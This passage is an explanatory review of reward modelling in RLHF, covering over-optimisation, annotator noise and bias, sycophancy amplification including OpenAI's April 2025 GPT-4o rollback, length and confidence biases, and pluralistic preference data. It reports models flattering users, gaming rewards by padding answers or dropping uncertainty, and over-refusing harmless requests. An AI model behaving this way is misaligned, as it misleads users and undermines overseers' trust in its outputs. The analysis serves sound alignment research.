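The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / 2b, where the gain is a² / 4b, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving b therefore doubles the largest gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

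Training reward models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, whereas using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, so the models trained on small datasets were short of information, not training time.

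The KL penalty, the usual defence, made the policy stop moving away from the starting model earlier, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. This suggests that stopping training sooner would have worked as well, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings.

### Diminishing returns from more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat training as picking a good response from a large pool whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The gain over the starting model can then be at most

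σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses in the pool that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many normal draws lies only slightly further out each time the number of draws doubles.

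Even if every response were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests allowing a KL divergence equal to the logarithm of pM, because allowing less wastes information and allowing more risks over-optimisation. A developer who doubles the data should therefore allow only about 0.7 more.

To test this, the researchers had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label pairs of responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena. They then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. The best gain each trained model achieved grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M fitted that model's results almost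 equally well, so the experiment is better evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

The curve may not hold for human data, because a model supplied the labels. The optimisation was also either best-of-n or a calculation of the ideal policy, without training a policy. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts. The smallest covered only two, and some of the later gain presumably came from variety. The theory also assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, so it does not rule out faster progress from fresh comparisons of an improving policy's responses, which is where Kim and colleagues found their savings.

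### How often annotators agree

Human judgements are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time, even though they had not taken the screening test. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other at a similar rate, about 73%, in earlier work on summaries.

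Some of this disagreement reflects differing values, but part of it is error, and a majority vote can correct independent errors. If each annotator picks the better response with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 72% then implies that each is right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. That majority should agree with an outside judge who is as accurate as a single annotator 78% of the time.

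Stiennon and colleagues observed nearly this when they took the majority of three annotators, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The calculation treats every pair as equally hard, which is false, since agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85% depending on the annotator and the pair. Still, much of the error seems to have been independent between annotators. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that annotators and researchers shared.

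Reward models tolerate a good deal of independent noise. Aouad and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The gains still grew roughly as before, though the fit was looser, and the researchers suspect such noise averages out only with more comparisons. This noise was fairly benign because the Bradley-Terry model mostly reverses labels when two responses are close in quality. Annotators who are confidently wrong about a large difference would do more damage.

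Apple reported in 2025 that its graders disagreed on about 20 to 30% of a random sample of its preference data, usually when prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. To select prompts for reinforcement learning, it therefore trained a separate reward model to predict, among other things, how consistent the judgements on a prompt would be, then kept the highest-scoring prompts among those with similar meanings. Compared with Apple's previous text prompts, the new set raised overall satisfaction in human tests by 1.3 to 2.0% and scores on automatic tests by 4 to 10%.

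Selecting the top-ranked prompts within each group of similar prompts limits the loss of coverage. But filtering for consistency will still tend to remove subjective and obscure requests, which users do send. The reward becomes less noisy, but the model gets less training on the requests where good judgement is hardest.

### Errors that annotators share

Averaging works only if the errors point in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens if working conditions push many annotators the same way. Their example is people who judge distressing material for long hours and come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. Let p₀ be the share who would normally prefer such a response, f the fraction of judgements made under strain, and δ the change that strain causes. The recorded share is then

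p₀ + f · δ

If bias shifts a fifth of the judgements by 15 percentage points towards one answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Increasing the number of independent judgements from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error from 1.6 points to 0.16, but it doesn't remove the 3-point bias.

Shared conditions also make the judgements less informative. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. The usual check, measuring how often annotators agree, does not reveal this problem, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

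A split of 53 to 47 corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.12. In the ideal solution under a KL penalty, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(0.12 / β), which is about 1.6 for a β of 0.25 and about 400 for InstructGPT's 0.02. It is unknown whether this happens in practice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no preference data, and all the numbers in their example are illustrative. The evidence of strain on workers comes mainly from content moderation, and there is little public information about the conditions of people who rank responses.

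A company that keeps timestamps and annotator identities could check whether annotators' choices drift during a working session or after a run of distressing prompts. If the choices stay stable once the company allows for topic, model version and changed instructions, it becomes less likely that long sessions or distressing prompts affect annotators' judgements.

### Why preference training can increase sycophancy

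There is much better evidence for another shared bias, sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. People often like to hear that they are right, so preference data can favour sycophantic responses. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove under what conditions training makes sycophancy worse.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let g(x, y) be 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it does not. The average of g is then the probability of agreement. Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. With β as the weight itself, their theorem is

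E[g] under π\* − E[g] under π₀ = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalising sum from the ideal policy's formula, and the covariance is over the starting model's responses. Training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when agreeing responses have larger weights exp(r/β), on average, than the others.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction, and β is 0.25. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, or 0.43. Training multiplies them by exp(0.5 / 0.25), about 7.4, which raises the odds to about 3.2 and the probability to about 76%. If correction earns 0.5 more instead, training divides the odds by 7.4 and the probability of agreement falls to about 5%.

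| Extra reward for agreeing | Agreement before | After, β = 0.25 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 76% | 98% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| −0.5 | 30% | 5% | 0.3% |

A mild bias among annotators is enough to produce a gap of 0.5, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 62% of them prefer the agreeing response. This 62 to 38 split in the judgements becomes 76 to 24 in the model's behaviour, and with stronger optimisation the model almost never gives the correction.

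When optimisation is weak, only the average reward of each group of responses matters, but strong optimisation gives more weight to the extremes. For example, responses that correct the user might all earn 0, while 95% of those that agree earn −0.2 and 5%, perhaps the most charming, earn 1. Agreement has the lower average reward, and weak optimisation (β = 1) reduces its share of responses from 30% to 28%. Stronger optimisation (β = 0.25) raises it to about 57%, because training concentrates on the 5% that earn 1. A developer who checks only average rewards would miss this increase.

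The researchers also trace the gap back to the annotators. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes correctly, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that annotators choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two correcting ones, cannot create the gap.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are by adding a user's wrong guess to factual questions, or by having the user challenge the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

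The sign of the gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and less common on the rest. This is good support for the mechanism, because the researchers had measured the gap on another model's responses. It is weaker evidence of how much sycophancy ordinary users meet, because the researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct, and on most prompts the reward models scored the correction higher. The theorem assumes unlimited preference data and a perfectly optimised policy.

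Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. A user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer a response that repeats it, whereas an independent annotator might not hold that belief. They did not test this, but chatbot companies collect this kind of judgement whenever they ask users to rate a reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

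OpenAI used ratings of this sort in the reward for an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and completed the release on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by the Sunday after the release. The company changed the model's background instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

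The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI had reason to think the ratings would be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable responses. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not say how much each change contributed.

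Testing did not stop the release. The model did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used in the reward. People who enjoy flattery will rate it well in both the trial and the training data.

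OpenAI writes that people had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Agreeing with someone's plan to quit a job or stop speaking to a relative does more harm than agreeing with a wrong guess in a quiz. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a rare kind of request came from many people.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published during the rollback, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also said that it would test for sycophancy before releases and would let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. These explanations fit the theorem well, but they are a company's account of its own mistake and include no figures, so they cannot establish that the ratings were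 the main cause.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Annotators and reward models also respond to features that have little to do with the content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. Length has received the most attention, and efforts to correct length bias have changed the problem.

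*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with an incorrect solution, a correct solution of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct solution (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

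None of the five models reliably chose the correct solution regardless of length. An older model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually chose the correct one after it was padded, so it was evidently rewarding the padding. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove this preference. This changed the bias, which is encouraging, but overcorrected it, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

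The same five models scored confident answers too highly. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, their accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such a reward can teach a policy to stop expressing uncertainty.

Written criteria do not necessarily solve the length problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training against rubrics, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length was almost unrelated to meeting criteria that require something to be absent. This is a correlation, and some of the added text may have been useful. But a rubric that mostly lists things to include clearly encourages longer responses.

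### Correcting the reward

The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward for responses with the unwanted feature. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. In the example, this penalty equals the gap of 0.5, and subtracting it from the reward for agreeing responses leaves agreement at 30%. They prove that no other policy that avoids the increase is closer to the one ordinary training would produce.

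Applying the penalty requires a program that can detect agreement, even tacit agreement, and identify the belief as false. A policy optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

A penalty can also create new problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that fell with every token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. The model answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, though its score on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

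Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from one flaw in the reward to another. A simpler explanation may be that admissions of doubt and intermediate reasoning take up words, so a model under pressure to be brief drops them. Either way, the correction achieved its target but made the answers worse. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

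Another approach is to edit the reward model. Fein and colleagues found a direction in its internal activations that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removed it before the model computed the score. This reduced length bias in both older and newer models without a significant loss of accuracy on a general test of reward models. Similar edits worked for expressions of uncertainty. The method did not work for sycophancy, probably because agreement is often the right response, so removing its influence entirely would also lower the scores of correct answers.

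### Whether more data can remove the bias

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that these repairs do not address the cause. Asking which response is better combines many considerations into a single choice, so agreement with the user can easily pass for quality. "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem", he writes, because the fault lies in the structure of the signal. He recommends asking people what is wrong with a response instead, since he thinks errors are finite and can be checked one by one. The position paper reports no experiments.

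Collecting more judgements does not correct a bias in them. If 62% of annotators prefer responses that agree with the user, more of their judgements only help the reward model learn that preference reliably.

His conclusion does not follow for preference data collected in other ways. By the same theorem, if annotators had the correct answer in front of them and 62% preferred the correction, training in the earlier example would reduce agreement from 30% to 5%. The public reward models already scored corrections higher on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, and curated data reversed the length bias in several newer models. Developers can change what the data rewards by changing who judges, what the judges know and what they are asked.

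Asking people to identify faults also has limits. An annotator who shares the user's misconception will not mark agreement with it as an error, and a user may give a thumbs-down to a reply that rightly contradicts them. A model trained only on prohibitions can also satisfy them by doing nothing, as when the models that Zbib and colleagues trained only on refusals rejected most harmless requests. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone still need positive preferences, so he is in effect proposing to handle checkable errors separately. That seems sensible for facts but less promising for personal advice, where flattery rarely involves a false statement that anyone could check.

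Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction of a biased reward from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overshot, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. The difference appears only in what the policy writes after it is optimised against the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections and found none that reported the evidence needed to confirm success, so it is unclear how many of the corrections worked. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside the share of correct answers.

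## Whose preferences the data records

When developers correct a reward that favors flattery or padding, they assume that nearly everyone considers these faults. But people want different answers to many prompts, so the reward depends on whom the developers asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that its method aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and makes no claim about human values in general.

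### The people behind InstructGPT

The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so a contractor's ranking partly reflected the researchers' policy. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, so the data doesn't show whether a second contractor would have disagreed on those comparisons.

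OpenAI tested whether its reward models could predict the choices of contractors whose judgements were not in the training data. It split the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this so that each group was left out once. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors whose judgements were in the training data and 69.6% for those left out. Two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted an unfamiliar contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor's choice would have.

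The small drop shows that the reward models had learned more than the tastes of particular individuals. It is weak evidence about the preferences of wider populations, because all five groups came from the same vendors and worked from the same instructions. The separately hired contractors, who also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, came from those vendors too. Neither result can rule out a preference that all these people shared but most of the world did not.

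### How training magnifies a majority

Even with a perfectly representative sample, training may not reproduce how people's preferences are split. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the starting model writes each half the time. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the ideal policy's odds of writing A are the odds among people, 1.5 to 1, raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model writes A about 98% of the time. With β = 1, it writes A 60% of the time.

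| β | 55% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general case. If a share p of annotators prefers a response, its probability under the ideal policy is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β). They report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. A policy that falls short of the ideal will magnify differences in preference less, but the effect is still visible in practice. When they asked a DPO-trained model for short stories about a doctor and a relative, it often reused the same doctor's name and family relationship.

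Whether magnification does harm depends on why people disagreed. If 40% of annotators misread a sum, a model that reproduced this split would get the sum wrong 40% of the time, so following the majority is much better. If 40% of bereaved users would like religious comfort and 60% would not, the votes split the same way, but magnifying the majority's preference nearly eliminates the answer that the minority wanted. In HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, annotators disagree about 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error.

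Setting β to 1 restores the original shares only if the starting model is evenly split. If it writes A just 10% of the time, the trained model will write A 14% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the KL penalty into its two components and give each its own weight:

E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

The entropy H(π) measures how varied the policy's responses are. The cross-entropy H(π, π₀) is high when the policy writes things the starting model would rarely write. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model that started at 10% ends up writing A about 55% of the time, close to the 60% among the voters.

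In their experiments, the best results came from values of α between β and 1. Quality declined as α approached 1, perhaps because a policy that reproduces people's disagreements also reproduces their mistakes. The method lets developers choose how strongly to favour the majority, but someone still has to decide which disagreements are worth preserving.

### From opinion surveys to PRISM

Researchers first looked for gaps between models and the public by giving models existing opinion surveys. OpinionQA, a 2023 test, compared a model's answers with those of demographic groups, and GlobalOpinionQA did the same for countries. These tests showed that "human preferences" needed a more precise definition, but social surveys do not cover what people want from a chatbot. Later work found that a model's survey answers often differ from the opinions in its free-form writing.

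PRISM, a 2024 dataset, separately records the choices of 1,500 people who talked to chatbots about subjects related to their values and were offered responses from 21 models. Anthropic's earlier HH-RLHF had 115 annotators, 28 of whom did most of the annotation, and its published data does not show who chose what. But only 1% of PRISM's comparisons were in a language other than English, and its participants could still choose only among answers that models tended to write.

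### Answers that annotators never see

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Meta, tested how much that restriction matters. Their example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, an annotator who wants the religious reply has to pick the least bad. The recorded preference then compares only secular replies and doesn't show how any of them compares with the missing religious one.

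The researchers first measured what people wanted. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or story ideas. Every prompt came with four short answers: the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3, a balanced answer, and two that leaned towards opposite values.

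For 70% of the prompts, those values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- **Traditional against secular-rational.** Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and deference to authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
- **Survival against self-expression.** Survival values give priority to economic and physical security, while self-expression values give priority to personal autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

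Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. A secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, a balanced answer as 0.5 and a traditional or survival-oriented answer as 0. Scores varied widely within each country and looked similar across countries, so a separate model for each nation would not settle the disagreement.

The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place each answer relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models scored toward both secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The models leaned less toward these values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

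The 41% covers only cases in which people chose something other than Llama's default reply, so it is not the share of people whom current models satisfy. The researchers left out the default because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, and including it would have given those values two of the four options. People in the United States chose the default 61% of the time, far more than the 25% expected by chance, and people elsewhere chose it between 35% and 53% of the time. When the researchers included these choices, the scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

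The exclusion also makes individual scores unreliable. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, and removing the default choices leaves about three scored choices for each dimension. Someone who chose at random among the other three answers would have about a 30% chance of scoring below 0.2 or above 0.8. The models' scores are steadier because they average over many more prompts, so part of the contrast between scattered people and clustered models comes from the measurement. Chance does not explain why the models all cluster in the same corner.

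The count of missing answers is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the survey. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt, the most that annotators usually see. They report that traditional answers were missing from 60 to 80% of these sets, as were survival-oriented answers. On average across models, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. The first figure implies that 85% had no traditional answer, slightly outside the reported range. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help.

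Showing annotators more samples would solve the problem slowly. If a model writes a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four answers will include at least one about 15% of the time, and an annotator would need to read 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing one.

### Asking for varied responses

The researchers found a remedy that needs far fewer resources. They asked one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any particular value. Each response then depends on the others, so the model is less likely to repeat the same kind of answer. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did by default.

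To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues prepared three sets of responses to PRISM's prompts: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses that Llama 3.3 had varied on request. GPT-4o played an annotator who always preferred one of the four values. The researchers then tried several training methods on each set and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained model expressed that value more than the original model did. These are the win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

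| Value that the annotator preferred | Samples from one model | Samples from 21 models | Varied on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

A win rate of 50% means no change. The model learned almost nothing about traditional or survival values from ordinary samples, and using 21 models instead of one helped only a little. Varied responses also helped with the values the models already favoured, which makes sense, since it is hard to learn a preference for secular answers when all four answers are secular.

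Zhang and colleagues report win rates of about 70 to 90% for fine-tuning on varied responses, which is somewhat generous because the rates for secular-rational values ranged from 55% to 70% across methods and model sizes. In one test without fine-tuning, where the smaller Llama's prompt included examples of survival-oriented choices, PRISM's original responses worked better than the varied ones.

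GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the experiment shows that varied responses make a known preference learnable, but not that people with traditional values would like the trained model. A model that has to produce "diverse values" might write a caricature of a religious answer, which religious annotators might reject. The two dimensions are also coarse. The definition of survival values given to GPT-4o combines a concern for security with distrust of foreigners, but someone who wants thrifty travel advice may be tolerant. The researchers accept that two dimensions leave out much of human variation and treat them as a minimum that preference data should capture.

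They then used varied responses to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of real people's choices:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how opinion divides on a single question. Annotators had instructions to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. OpenAI's contractors had instead followed detailed guidelines, so the two datasets record different things, though both are called preferences.

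### Whether the judgements are preferences at all

Better sampling helps only if the people in the sample have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often do not. They draw on a long tradition in survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion and replied out of politeness. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four things that a recorded judgement can be:

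- a non-attitude, where the person has no preference and answers anyway
- a constructed preference, which the person puts together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind
- a measurement artefact, such as a misread task
- a genuine preference, which stays much the same when the question is repeated or reworded

They looked for these in PRISM, where people rated responses on a scale up to 100 and sometimes rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Of 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

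Those percentages describe cases that the researchers selected for inconsistency. Among all 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in about 20%, so most were fairly stable. The paper also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if people who rated few such pairs were much less consistent than people who rated many.

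The researchers found similar instability in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

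Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency, but there may be a simpler explanation. A person who rates every dangerous prompt near 100 has almost no room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may select the strictest annotators rather than the most reliable ones. The researchers say they do not know whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

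Defenders of preference data can reply that it was never meant to record fixed opinions. If someone prefers A to B 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model treats this as a weak preference and assigns a moderate reward gap. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but point out that the same formula cannot distinguish a weak preference from a reaction to wording. They also allow that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes easier than answering the abstract questions Converse studied. Their evidence comes from ratings on a scale, and people might well be more consistent when they compare responses.

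Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) also reply, in *Position*, that developers already dismiss too much disagreement as error. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure mistakes. This is only a partial reply, because a dataset can contain both real conflicts of value and arbitrary answers. Their argument concerns differences between people, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues measured differences between one person's answers on separate occasions.

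The distinction matters in practice because training can magnify a small bias in the votes. Random votes mostly cancel out, but if the wording or order of the responses shifts otherwise arbitrary votes to a 55 to 45 split, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 will write the favoured response 88% of the time. Repeating a small share of the items with the wording or order changed would reveal such a bias.

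### Ways to handle disagreement

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that no single system can suit everyone's preferences. Researchers have proposed several responses, which solve different parts of the problem.

**Representative sampling** changes who the annotators are. Xu and colleagues recommend treating a preference dataset like an opinion poll. Developers would define the population, recruit by quota, record annotators' backgrounds and reweight the answers where groups are missing. Outsiders can seldom check whether companies do this, since makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

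Recruiting a representative sample is also difficult. When Zhang and colleagues recruited for Community Alignment, annotators over 55 often needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. The instructions were in English, so all annotators needed to know some. The researchers gave up on balancing education and published a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Even an ideal sample would not affect magnification.

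**Keeping individual judgements** preserves disagreement between annotators. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, at first contained only the average of several annotators' scores but later included the separate scores. With these, a developer can distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of people love and half dislike. This requires several judgements per prompt, so a fixed budget covers fewer prompts.

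A developer who has the individual judgements must still decide what the model should do with them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims. A model can present the range of views that people hold, answer faithfully from a perspective that the user specifies, or give each answer as often as the population would. They warn that a model can match a population while misrepresenting everyone in it. For example, if 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer A, a model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall average of 50%.

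Matching the population's shares also satisfies fewer users than always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of users want A and the rest want B, a model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives users their preferred answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always writes A does so 60% of the time. Proportional answers may be worth that loss on political questions, where a single dominant answer could narrow public debate. When a user asks for comfort, it would be better to find out what that user wants.

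**Personalisation** does this by learning each user's preferences, and in the example it could in principle satisfy everyone. It needs a lot of data from each person, which is one reason Community Alignment collected more conversations per annotator than PRISM did. It also needs preferences stable enough to learn. Guessing them from nationality or age invites stereotypes, and Wu and Bodhwani note that views vary widely within any demographic group. A personalised reward could also make sycophancy worse, since a user's false beliefs are easy to mistake for preferences. Some answers also affect other people, who have no say in the user's settings.

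When one answer has to serve many people, **collective choice rules** specify how to combine their judgements. Ordinary reward modelling already combines judgements, and according to Slocum and colleagues, earlier work analysed it as a form of the Borda count, in which an option earns points for every rival it beats on each ballot. One alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

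The rules can favour different answers. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, answer A might be worth 1 to a 60% majority and 0 to everyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.6 to the majority and 0.55 to the minority. A has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.58. MaxMin's rule picks the compromise, because the worst-served group gets 0.55 from it and 0 from A. This rule protects minorities, but it can give a very small group a veto, and the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. The rule also requires comparing how much an answer matters to different people, which votes alone do not measure.

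For decisions that allow no compromise, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts that issue one binding ruling and publish the dissents. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which a language model helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by drafting shared statements from the members' written views.

When a developer writes and publishes principles for how its model should behave, it takes that decision away from annotators. Annotators or other models then judge responses against the principles. OpenAI's written instructions to its contractors already served part of this purpose. Publishing the principles lets outsiders see and dispute them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues for principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. A company's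 published principles may not meet that standard, because publishing them doesn't give the public a vote on them.

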